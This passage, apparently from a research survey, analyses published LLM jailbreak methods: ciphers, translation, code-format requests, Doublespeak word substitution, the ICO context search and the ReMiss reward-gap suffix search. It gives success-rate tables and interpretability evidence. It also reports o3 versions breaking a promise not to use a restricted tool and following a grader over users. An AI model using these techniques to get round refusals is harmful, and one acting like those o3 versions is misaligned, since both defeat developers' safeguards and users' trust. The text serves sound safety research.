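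Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured how much this recovery matters. Their main cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another fixed letter. GPT-4.1 mini could not read it. It scored 0% on enciphered versions of three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and gave no harmful answers to enciphered harmful requests. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on enciphered text, its scores on the enciphered tests rose to between 53% and 90%, none more than ten points below its scores in plain English. Its rate of harmful answers to enciphered requests rose to 74.3%, compared with 13.3% for plain ones.

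Fine-tuning probably accounts for some of this, because the training text included enciphered harmful material and the model had given no harmful answers to plain requests beforehand. Li and colleagues also tested models without retraining them, instead putting examples of the cipher in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 2.3% of plain requests and 43.0% of enciphered ones, and still did almost as well on the ordinary tests. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0%. Both models could evidently read the cipher well enough to answer, but enciphering the requests weakened their refusals more than their abilities.

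A cipher is thus a semantic attack in that the target has to work out what the text means, but the attacker makes it by changing only the surface. Whether a search can express the attack depends on how the attacker makes the prompt. A program that only shifts letters can produce every prompt in that cipher, however much understanding the target needs to read them.

Translation differs on this point. A translated request is fluent and has no removable part, so it meets both of Pratap and colleagues' conditions even though the attacker has added no story or argument. But a good translation depends on what the sentence means, so no rule about characters can produce it. A search needs a translation system, usually a language model.

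Requests written as code are harder to classify. A database query for the jam recipe might read `SELECT method FROM recipes WHERE food = 'plum jam'`. A fixed template could wrap any request in a few lines of code, but a program that writes a proper query has to work out which part of the request names the thing wanted and which part is a condition. *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write such versions in query languages, in data formats and in syntaxes that the model invented. The simplest ones succeeded close to 90% of the time on models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining them with other kinds of change raised the rate above 96%, and the success rate on OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, was 78%. Yoosuf and colleagues think safety training concentrates on natural language and transfers poorly to other syntaxes.

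Their classification divides attacks differently from the other two. It groups encoding, translation and role play as changes of content, and treats code as a change of structure.

| Attack | What can produce it | Fluent text? | Short removable part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | A fixed rule, once a search has found the suffix | No | Yes |
| Letter cipher | A fixed rule | No | No |
| Translation | A translation system | Yes, in the other language | No |
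| Request as a query | A template for simple cases, otherwise a language model | Yes, as code | No |
| Role play fitted to the request | A person or a language model | Yes | Usually not |

### Doublespeak: making one word stand for another

Meaning displacement changes what one word in a request refers to, while leaving the request's script, language and grammar alone. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Doublespeak. Suppose a model has learned to refuse cake recipes. An attacker collects some sentences about cake, replaces "cake" with "zebra" throughout, and then asks how to make a zebra. Because the sentences mention things like slices of zebra and candles on a zebra, a reader can tell that "zebra" means cake.

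When Yona and colleagues gave ChatGPT a harmless prompt of this kind, it replied with a recipe that called for flour, sugar and eggs and explained how to layer two batters to make stripes. Zebra cake is a real dessert, so the ordinary sense of the word may have helped. Another harmless example avoids this problem by replacing "bake" with "sleep" and "cake" with "truck". Llama 3.1 8B responded by explaining how to sleep a truck in a preheated oven. Nobody makes a dessert by that name, so the model must have taken the meaning from the context.

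For the tests with harmful requests, the researchers took 520 requests from a standard set and had a language model simplify each one until it contained a single harmful idea. Their results appear below, with figures they took from earlier studies of other attacks. FlipAttack hides a request by reversing its text, so it is a surface transformation.

| Target | Doublespeak | PAIR | TAP | FlipAttack |
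|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| OpenAI o1 (o1-preview for PAIR and TAP) | 15% | 16% | 20% | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 20% | 28% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B (the instruction-tuned version for Doublespeak and FlipAttack) | 88% | 66% | 76% | 100% |

Depending on meaning evidently does not make an attack stronger. Reversing the text did far better than Doublespeak on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the figures come from different studies and are only roughly comparable.

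The Doublespeak figures that Yona and colleagues report are also average scores, not success rates in the usual sense. The judge gave a refusal 0 and any other reply up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing it was. A figure of 31% could mean full answers to 31% of the requests or mediocre answers to twice as many. The judge was also instructed to give the higher score when in doubt. On Llama 3.3 70B, Doublespeak scored as high as 75%, but asking for the harmful material directly scored 28%.

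The attack can fail because the model misses the hidden meaning, or because it recognises the meaning and refuses. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B took the stand-in word "potato" literally and wrote a lesson plan about washing and storing potatoes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the attack mostly failed on the smallest models because they missed the meaning. The larger models needed less context to pick it up, but they refused more often as the context grew. The choice of stand-in made little difference, with average scores between 52% and 56% for nouns, pronouns, adjectives and verbs.

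Yona and colleagues also present Doublespeak replies from newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the attack works. The Claude reply ended with a refusal.

Doublespeak fits Pratap and colleagues' definition poorly, even though it depends on meaning more directly than most role plays do. A single sentence of context was sometimes enough, and deleting that sentence disables the attack, so the prompt does have a short removable part. The deletion defence can work against GCG because removing the suffix leaves a plainly harmful request that a filter can catch. It would still fail against Doublespeak, because removing the sentence about candles leaves a harmless-looking question about making a zebra.

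### Reading a word's meaning inside the model

Yona and colleagues argue that the context changes the model's internal representation of the stand-in word until it resembles that of the forbidden one. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each token is represented by a long list of numbers, which every layer updates using the representations of earlier tokens. The numbers have no obvious interpretation, so researchers need a tool to translate them into words.

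The simplest such tool is the logit lens. In normal operation, the model multiplies the representation from its last layer by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the representation of token $i$ after layer $l$, the lens computes

$$p_i^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, h_i^{(l)}\right),$$

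leaving aside a normalisation step. The result is roughly the next-token prediction that the model would make if it skipped all its remaining layers.

On Llama 3 70B, the lens produced the forbidden word at the stand-in's position from about two thirds of the way through the network onwards. It also produced the forbidden word at the "a" just before the stand-in, starting earlier in the network. Yona and colleagues treat this as a slight spillover from an otherwise precise effect. But these models process text from left to right, so the representation of "a" cannot depend on the word after it. In the cake example, this would be like the model being about to predict "cake" after reading about candles and slices and then "how to make a". That would show that the model had inferred the topic from the context, not that the word "zebra" in the question had acquired a new meaning.

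The lens is also unreliable. On Llama 3.1 8B it produced mostly noise and never the forbidden word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports similar failures on two other model families. The likely reason it gives is that layers represent the same feature in different ways, so a matrix fitted to the last layer can decode earlier ones incorrectly.

For their main measurements, Yona and colleagues used Patchscopes. As Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Patchscopes*, explain, this method uses the model's own language abilities to describe its hidden representations. In the version used for Doublespeak, the steps are as follows:

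1. Run the model on the attack prompt and copy the representation of the stand-in word after some layer $l$.
2. Give the model a second prompt that consists of words paired with themselves, such as "cat" with "cat" and "hello" with "hello", and ends with a question mark in place of a word.
3. Overwrite the representation of the question mark with the copied one, and let the model continue.
4. Repeat for every layer.

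The pattern calls for repetition, so the model should produce whatever word the copied representation stands for. If it produces "zebra", the representation still has its usual meaning at that layer. If it produces "cake", the context has replaced that meaning.

Yona and colleagues did this for 29 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. In the early layers, the harmless word had a high probability and the forbidden word a low one. In later layers, the harmless word became less probable and the forbidden word much more probable. At layer 12, which other research had linked to refusal in this model, the harmless reading was still dominant.

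This order suggests how the attack might get past the model's safety training. If refusal depends mainly on early representations, the check happens while the model still represents "zebra" as an animal, before it represents it as cake. This would be the same kind of fault as a time-of-check to time-of-use bug in software, where a program approves a file and someone swaps the file before the program opens it.

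### Cause or correlation

The timing explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The measurements were taken only from 29 requests on which the attack had worked. Without the same curves for failed attacks, it is unclear whether the change in meaning separates success from failure. A model that refuses because it has detected the hidden request might show the same shift.

The method may also produce part of the pattern. Yona and colleagues note that Patchscopes tends to reflect the current word in early layers and the next word in later ones. The harmless word would then fade in later layers even in an ordinary sentence about zebras. The rise of the forbidden word is better evidence, because an ordinary sentence would give no reason to expect it.

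The link to layer 12 is looser than the curves make it appear. It comes from a method that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied to 13 open models. They averaged a model's representations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction $r$. With $\hat{r}$ as the same direction scaled to length one, they then removed it from every representation $x$ while the model ran:

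$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

When Arditi and colleagues removed a direction from the models' internal representations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the representation and the models' behaviour changed as a result.

However, Arditi and colleagues took the direction from the tokens that follow the instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. By layer 12, the activations at those tokens could contain information from every sentence in the context, including the ones about candles and slices. The model could therefore have information about cake at that layer even though it still represents "zebra" as an animal. The most effective direction came from one layer, but the researchers removed it from every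 layer, so the experiment does not show that the model checks for harm at layer 12 and not at any later layer.

A representation that researchers can decode may also play no part in the model's answer. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call such a representation inert. They gave four open models long sequences of unrelated words in which a hidden grid or line determined which words could follow each other. The models' representations came to mirror this layout, and the models usually chose a valid next word when continuing a sequence. They often failed when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, even though their representations mirrored the layout equally well.

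Doublespeak differs because the model clearly uses the hidden meaning somewhere, since it answers the hidden question. But it might take the topic directly from the surrounding sentences, with the altered representation of the stand-in word as a by-product. Two tests would help to decide, though Yona and colleagues report neither. If the timing explanation is right, inserting the representation of "cake" at the position of "zebra" in an early layer should make the model refuse again. If the model still gave a cake recipe after a researcher restored the ordinary representation of "zebra" in the later layers, it would have to be getting the topic from somewhere else.

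Yona and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, in which the representation holds both meanings at once, with enough of the forbidden one to produce an answer but too little to trigger a refusal. The Gemma results fit this explanation, since more context led the larger models to refuse more often. These results would also fit the timing explanation if more context made the shift happen in an earlier layer. Their advice that defences should monitor representations throughout the network remains untested under either explanation, because they did not evaluate a defence.

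### ICO: searching for a better context

Doublespeak involves no search. The attacker generates some context, swaps the words and sends the prompt. *ICO* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a search and put the average success rate of earlier attacks of this type at about 37.5%. That is exactly the average of the four Doublespeak figures in the table above, but the 88% on one small Llama model raises it considerably, and the other three average 21%.

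Zhu and colleagues suspected that the quality of the context explained much of the variation. They took 120 harmful requests, replaced the harmful term in each with a meaningless placeholder, and generated ten contexts per request. They asked each of four target models what the 1,200 prompts meant. The models recovered the full meaning of only 20.5% to 32.0% of the prompts. For roughly another third to half of the prompts, they identified the hidden term but misunderstood the request in some way.

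Models were also more likely to answer a prompt in full when they had fully recovered its meaning than when they had recovered little of it. The difference ranged from 22.5 percentage points on one model to only 1.3 on another. Even the larger difference doesn't show that recovering the meaning caused the full answers, because some requests may be both easier to hint at and less likely to be refused. On the model with the 1.3-point difference, understanding the request can't have been the main obstacle.

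Zhu and colleagues then compared good and bad contexts, wrote down what the good ones had in common, and used this to revise every context once. The number of fully recovered prompts rose from 246 to 548 on GPT-5.4 Nano, and by at least 60% on the other three models. This is stronger evidence that the context's wording affects whether a model understands the hidden request, because the researchers changed the wording and measured the result.

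Their search, Iterative Context Optimization (ICO), builds on this. It works much like PAIR, except that the attacker model writes and revises only the context, while the question stays the same. After each failed attempt, the judge describes what the target misunderstood. The search stops after at most 25 rounds. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests that got a full answer.

| Target | Doublespeak | FlipAttack | 25 independent contexts | ICO |
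|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0% | 2.0% | 43.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.5% | 91.5% | 83.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.5% | 5.5% | 59.0% | 77.5% |
| Average | 33.2% | 52.7% | 68.7% | 86.0% |

In the column for 25 independent contexts, the program writes new contexts without learning from the replies. This version achieves about two thirds of ICO's gain over Doublespeak (35.5 of 52.8 points). More attempts probably account for much of that, but this version also differs from Doublespeak in other ways, such as its use of placeholders. The remaining 17.3 points come from feedback, since ICO had the same number of attempts. Most of ICO's improvement came in the first five rounds, and extending the search from 25 rounds to 40 added at most six points.

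These success rates are high, but several of the targets are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and the results may not carry over to the strongest models. GPT-5.4 Nano was the most resistant, and it fully answered 57.5% of the requests. If replies with any meaningful harmful information also count, the success rate on that model is 81.5% for ICO and 34.0% for Doublespeak.

The search did better with placeholders than with harmless words, by about ten points on average. This counts against the idea that Doublespeak works because traces of the harmless meaning hide the forbidden one, since a placeholder has no harmless meaning. Real words may still help hide the request, but their usual meanings would also have to make it harder to recover, by enough to outweigh that benefit. In either case, the attack depends mostly on the context. In a version for models that accept images, Zhu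 and colleagues tied the placeholder to a harmless picture, such as one of an apple, and still got full answers to 63.2% of requests on average.

### What find-and-replace leaves out

The substitution in Doublespeak is as mechanical as a cipher. A rule that changes "cake" to "zebra" needs no information about either word, and any search library could include it. The rule turns "how do I make a cake" into "how do I make a zebra", but a model given only the new question has no information linking "zebra" to cake. A forbidden request changed this way gets past the refusal because it no longer asks for anything forbidden. Find-and-replace can therefore express the substitution but not the whole attack, which also needs text that gives the new word its meaning.

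This text has to change with the request, unlike the explanation that accompanies a cipher. For example, the context for "zebra" has to be about cake, and a request about jam needs sentences about jam.

Doublespeak and ICO both get such sentences from a language model, but a program could instead look up sentences containing "cake" in a large archive of text and apply the same find-and-replace to them. The attack requires text about the topic, which can come from a person, an archive or a model. A search that only rearranges and re-encodes the request has no source of such text.

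A search with a source of text can express the attack, but many of its prompts will fail, as the low rates of full recovery in Zhu and colleagues' first experiment suggest. ICO makes good contexts much easier to find by using the target's replies to improve them. However, Zhu and colleagues' program varies only the context, and people supplied the rest of the attack. Yona and colleagues had already described the substitution, and Zhu and colleagues fixed the steps of replacing the harmful term, writing a context around it and placing the context before the question.

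ICO's success therefore shows that a search can improve an attack within a class people have already named. It doesn't show whether a search would come up with the class by itself. To test that, a researcher would have to run an attacker model, with no hint about substituting words, against models that are vulnerable to Doublespeak and check whether any of its prompts displace a word's meaning.

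## Attacks that exploit what training rewarded

Some jailbreaks succeed because training favoured the wrong response. Developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests, but training may still have made the harmful answer more likely on certain prompts. An attacker who finds such a prompt does not need to disguise the request.

Researchers use similar language for several different problems:

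- *Misranked replies.* On some prompts, the reward behind a model's training ranks a harmful reply above a safe one, and a user can exploit the error. This is reward exploitation in the sense that matters to a jailbreak search.
- *Pleasing a grader.* A model may learn to do whatever it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward, even when the user or the developer wants something else.
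- *Interference with training.* Someone corrupts the training data or the reward itself, which changes the model's weights and so lies outside any space of prompts.

The older terms "reward hacking" and "reward misspecification" usually describe cases where the trained system exploits a fault in its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and found that more capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user exploits the fault after training has ended, and the model receives no reward for complying. An automated search can also exploit errors in its own judge, but those are faults in the search, not in the target's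 training.

### The reward implied by a trained model

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) treats jailbreaking as a search for replies that the training reward ranks wrongly. Let $y^+$ be a safe reply to the prompt $x$, and $y^-$ a harmful one that people rate as worse. The reward $r$ is misspecified at $x$ if $r(x, y^-) > r(x, y^+)$. Outsiders can rarely check this directly, because training has several stages and developers seldom publish the reward. Xie and colleagues therefore infer a reward from how training changed the model's behaviour.

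Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before this training, called the reference model, and $\pi$ the model afterwards. A standard description of reinforcement learning from human feedback is that it looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The best possible solution satisfies

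$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

If training made a reply much more probable, the reward for it must have been high. The log ratio of the two probabilities is the *implicit reward*. Xie and colleagues leave out $\beta$, which doesn't affect which of two replies ranks higher, and $Z(x)$, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt. But $Z(x)$ does differ between prompts, and a jailbreak search changes the prompt, so comparing one reply's implicit reward across prompts would be misleading. Subtracting the implicit rewards of two replies to the same prompt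 removes the problem. This difference is the reward gap, or ReGap:

$$\Delta(x) = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Suppose that on a plain harmful request, the trained model refuses with probability 0.9 and the reference model with probability 0.3. The harmful reply has probability 0.01 under the trained model and 0.2 under the reference model. Then

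$$\Delta = \log\frac{0.9}{0.3} - \log\frac{0.01}{0.2} \approx 1.1 + 3.0 = 4.1.$$

The gap is positive, so training favoured the refusal. Now suppose an attacker adds some text, and the refusal has probability 0.2 under the trained model and 0.4 under the reference model, while the harmful reply has 0.3 and 0.2. The gap becomes

$$\Delta = \log\frac{0.2}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx -0.7 - 0.4 = -1.1.$$

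On this prompt, training made the refusal less likely and the harmful reply more likely, the opposite of what the developer intended.

The sign of the gap does not settle which reply the model will give, because the model's behaviour also depends on where training started. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi(y^+ \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \Delta(x).$$

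The left side is positive when the trained model is more likely to give the harmful reply than the refusal. An attacker can make it positive by lowering the gap or by finding a prompt that the reference model almost never refuses. The table adds two invented cases in which the gap favours one reply but the model is more likely to give the other.

| Prompt | Refusal: trained, reference | Harmful reply: trained, reference | ReGap | More likely reply |
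|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.01, 0.2 | +4.1 | Refusal |
| Attack that reverses the gap | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | −1.1 | Harmful |
| Attack that makes refusals rare in the reference model | 0.2, 0.02 | 0.5, 0.9 | +2.9 | Harmful |
| Reversed gap, but the model still refuses | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.05 | −1.0 | Refusal |

### How ReMiss searches for a reversed gap

Xie and colleagues built a search called ReMiss around this score. Like GCG, it leaves the request unchanged and varies a suffix. For each request in a training set, it samples a refusal from the target model to serve as $y^+$ and takes a harmful reply from the data set as $y^-$. The search then builds the suffix one token at a time:

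1. The reference model proposes several likely next tokens for each partial suffix.
2. The program computes how probable the target and the reference model would find the two replies after each extended suffix.
3. It keeps a few of the extended suffixes, choosing at random but favouring those with a lower gap and more natural wording.
4. It repeats the process until the suffix reaches a set length, and saves the best one.

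The program then fine-tunes a copy of the reference model on the saved suffixes so that the copy learns to write its own. After several rounds of searching and fine-tuning, the copy can write a suffix for a new request in seconds.

In the search, Xie and colleagues use a version of ReGap that gives the target model's probabilities much more weight than the reference model's, because this worked better. The last row of the table suggests why, since plain ReGap is −1.0 there even though the model still refuses. With a weight of ten on the target's terms, for example, the score would be about +15, and the search would continue. The weighted score depends mostly on which reply is more probable under the target model, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

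The reference model still matters. On Llama 2, ReMiss succeeded on 10.6% of test requests within ten attempts, but on none when the score had no reference model and only raised the probability of the harmful reply and lowered that of the refusal. This is probably because a search can make one particular refusal improbable without making the harmful reply more probable, for instance by leading the model to refuse in other words. The reference term reduces the credit for prompts that would make that refusal improbable in any model.

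ReMiss needs full access to the reference model, and it needs the probability that the target assigns to any reply the program supplies. It requires less access than GCG because it doesn't need the target's gradients. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's replies still can't run the search on it and, as with GCG, has to rely on transfer from an open model.

### What ReMiss achieved

The main tests used 104 harmful requests that were not part of the search. Each cell shows the share of requests for which at least one of ten suffixes worked, followed by the share for a single suffix. AdvPrompter is an earlier method that trains a suffix generator in nearly the same way, but its score depends only on the probability of the harmful reply.

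| Target | ReMiss | AdvPrompter | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94.2%, 48.1% | 67.5%, 19.5% | 81.2%, 29.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.1%, 49.0% | 87.5%, 33.4% | 82.7%, 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 88.5% | 96.1%, 54.3% | 99.0%, 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4%, 17.3% | 27.9%, 7.7% | not run |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.6%, 4.8% | 7.7%, 1.0% | 2.1%, 1.0% |

ReMiss and AdvPrompter share most of their method, so the comparison is mainly between their two scores. ReMiss did better on every target, but some of the differences are too small to mean much. When Xie and colleagues reran AdvPrompter on Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 74.0% of requests within ten attempts, 13.5 points below its published figure. Each ReMiss figure also comes from a single training run, and its lead on Llama 2 is three requests. Its lead of almost 27 points on Vicuna-13B is harder to attribute to chance.

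These rates use a lenient rule that counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. ReMiss also beat AdvPrompter when Llama Guard or GPT-4 judged the replies. Its suffixes read more like ordinary text than GCG's, and some that Xie and colleagues picked out were instructions to translate, continue a text or fill in a blank. With one attempt per request, ReMiss suffixes developed against Vicuna-7B worked on 22.1% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 3.1% for AdvPrompter. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ReMiss on current models.

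Xie and colleagues also tested how well each score predicts whether an attack on Vicuna-13B succeeds. Given a random successful attack and a random failed one, ReGap ranked the successful one as more promising 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the probability of the harmful reply. Almost every prompt with a negative gap was a jailbreak. However, the test counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases, and ReGap includes the probability of a refusal, so some of its advantage may come from this overlap.

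Xie and colleagues tested ReGap on five models whose training had been poisoned so that a secret trigger phrase made each one comply with harmful requests. ReGap was negative on nearly 99% of prompts with the trigger, compared with about 20% with no added text and about 40% with triggers meant for the other models. The test is less informative than it appears, because the harmful replies came from the triggered model itself. Those replies were bound to be fairly probable under the trigger, so a negative gap was close to guaranteed. The 20% result without a trigger suggests that the gap can also be negative when nobody has attacked the model.

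### When helpfulness and safety compete

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had already traced jailbreaks to training, without assuming that any one reward was wrong. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that forces the model to either give a restricted answer or do something that the rest of its training strongly discouraged. Wei and colleagues call this *competing objectives*.

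Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests for plum jam recipes, and a user asks it to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so training in following instructions favours obeying it. Refusals very rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model's initial training then favours continuing with a recipe. Wei and colleagues found that this attack stopped working on GPT-4 when they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting. Another attack, which forbids phrases common in refusals, failed on every request when they reversed its rules. The rest of each prompt stayed the same, which is good evidence that these particular instructions caused the harmful replies.

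Wei and colleagues also describe *mismatched generalization*, in which a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. The encoded requests described earlier fit this pattern. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested on models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They counted any on-topic reply as a success, regardless of its accuracy. Both models are now more than three years old.

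The two accounts overlap. If the reward for following an instruction outweighs the reward for refusing, the total reward ranks the harmful reply higher, and ReGap is negative even though each part of the reward worked as the developer intended. But some of the model's tendency to give the jam recipe comes from its initial training, before any reward. In the rearranged formula, that tendency is part of the reference model's term, not the gap. Refusals can be so rare after an agreeable opening in ordinary text that the model complies even though its implicit reward still favours refusing.

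Llama 2 seems to provide real examples. Some attacks on it succeeded even though the gap was still positive on every test request after ReMiss added its suffixes. A positive gap means that, by Xie and colleagues' own measure, the reward ranked the replies correctly.

### Does a misspecified reward explain a jailbreak?

ReGap measures how training changed the relative odds of two replies to a particular prompt. The formula can't establish why those odds changed, so it can't establish that a jailbreak worked because the reward was misspecified. One can compute an implicit reward for any two models that assign probabilities to text, even if no reward was used to train either of them.

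In several of Xie and colleagues' tests, the implicit reward can't be what training rewarded. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations that users had shared and did not train a reward model. ReMiss did best on Mistral-7B, which is not descended from Llama 2, the reference model in these experiments. When TinyLlama, a much smaller model, replaced the reference for attacks on Llama 2, the success rate within ten attempts stayed at 10.6%, but the single-attempt rate fell from 4.8% to zero. These substitutions make the method more practical, but they also suggest that the ratio is a useful score even when it doesn't recover a reward used in training.

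Even where a developer used a reward model, a negative gap could have at least three causes. People may have rated the replies wrongly. The reward model may have learned from correct ratings but generalised badly to unusual prompts. Or it may rank replies to those prompts correctly, but the language model never learned to produce the ones it ranks highly. The derivation leaves out this last possibility because it assumes that training found the best solution on every prompt, including those not seen in training.

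A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues for a version of the last explanation. On this view, the training signal was correct, because no annotator would have marked instructions for making a nerve agent as a good reply, but the model learned narrow rules for refusing familiar prompts instead of a general rule against helping people do serious harm. The argument is strong against annotator error in such clear cases but weaker against a faulty reward model, because annotators rate only some replies and a reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

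A commenter on the post objects that some jailbreaks deceive the model about the circumstances. A model that believes a false story may be gullible without having the wrong values. That may be true of persuasive stories, but it doesn't apply to a request in Morse code, which contains no false claims.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data, starting from the same language models. An explicit reward model adds a small component that turns the language model's internal representation of a reply into a score, while an implicit one uses the log ratio as the score. The implicit models relied more on the particular tokens in a reply. They usually ranked replies less accurately than the explicit models after the replies were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or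 better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. These results don't transfer directly to jailbreaks, which change the prompt rather than the reply, but they do show that an implicit reward model can rank replies wrongly when an explicit one trained on the same data ranks them correctly.

Razin and colleagues also show that a model can rank replies well without being able to produce good ones. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route 99.3% of the time on new examples, yet the model couldn't generate any correct routes. Similarly, a model's implicit reward could rank refusals above harmful replies on a prompt where the model seldom refuses.

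A developer could distinguish between these explanations by using the reward model from training to score both a refusal and the harmful reply for each successful jailbreak. If the harmful reply scored higher, the reward would be at fault, and if the refusal did, the language model would have failed to generalise. Xie and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the original rewards. *HARC* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for the failure to generalise. It finds that two open models represent harmfulness and refusal separately in some layers, and hypothesises that certain jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the harmfulness.

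Until someone runs such a test, "misspecified reward" mostly redescribes a jailbreak without explaining it. The redescription is still useful because it led to a better score for guiding the search. For the models with poisoned training, it also explains the jailbreak, because someone had corrupted the preferences they were trained on.

### Models that seek reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026; a summary of the longer paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Exploiting a faulty test isn't necessarily reward-seeking, because a model can do it out of habit without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards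 good behaviour.

Such a model is hard to recognise when the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore create a conflict by fine-tuning one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed, then give both copies the same programming tasks. The measure is $R_1 - R_2$, where $R_1$ is the rate at which the first copy uses the style that the grader prefers in its documents, and $R_2$ is the rate at which the second copy uses that same style. A large positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

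Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, because in early experiments models often inferred that if one authority liked a style, the others did too. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities, without safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader generally increased over the run, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little. In another experiment, a model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed it to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when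 they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise about as often as when they said that the grader rewarded finishing, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

This research measures a disposition and does not demonstrate a jailbreak. The o3 versions had no safety training to get around, and the experiments did not try to make a model answer requests it had learned to refuse. The beliefs also came from changes to the weights. Højmark and colleagues kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve such a claim or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and followed the user's.

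Another example is closer to an attack through text. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data indicating that a grader would reward even ones. A late version of o3 reasoned about the grader and answered 4. A search could easily include claims about graders among its candidates, so attacks of this kind are expressible. But this was a hand-picked transcript about a harmless request, so it doesn't show how often a similar claim would overcome a refusal in a finished product.

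### A score that reveals the gap

The misranked prompts that ReMiss finds are ordinary requests with readable suffixes, so any search that can write arbitrary suffixes could produce them. Its chance of finding them depends largely on whether its score can rank failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding.

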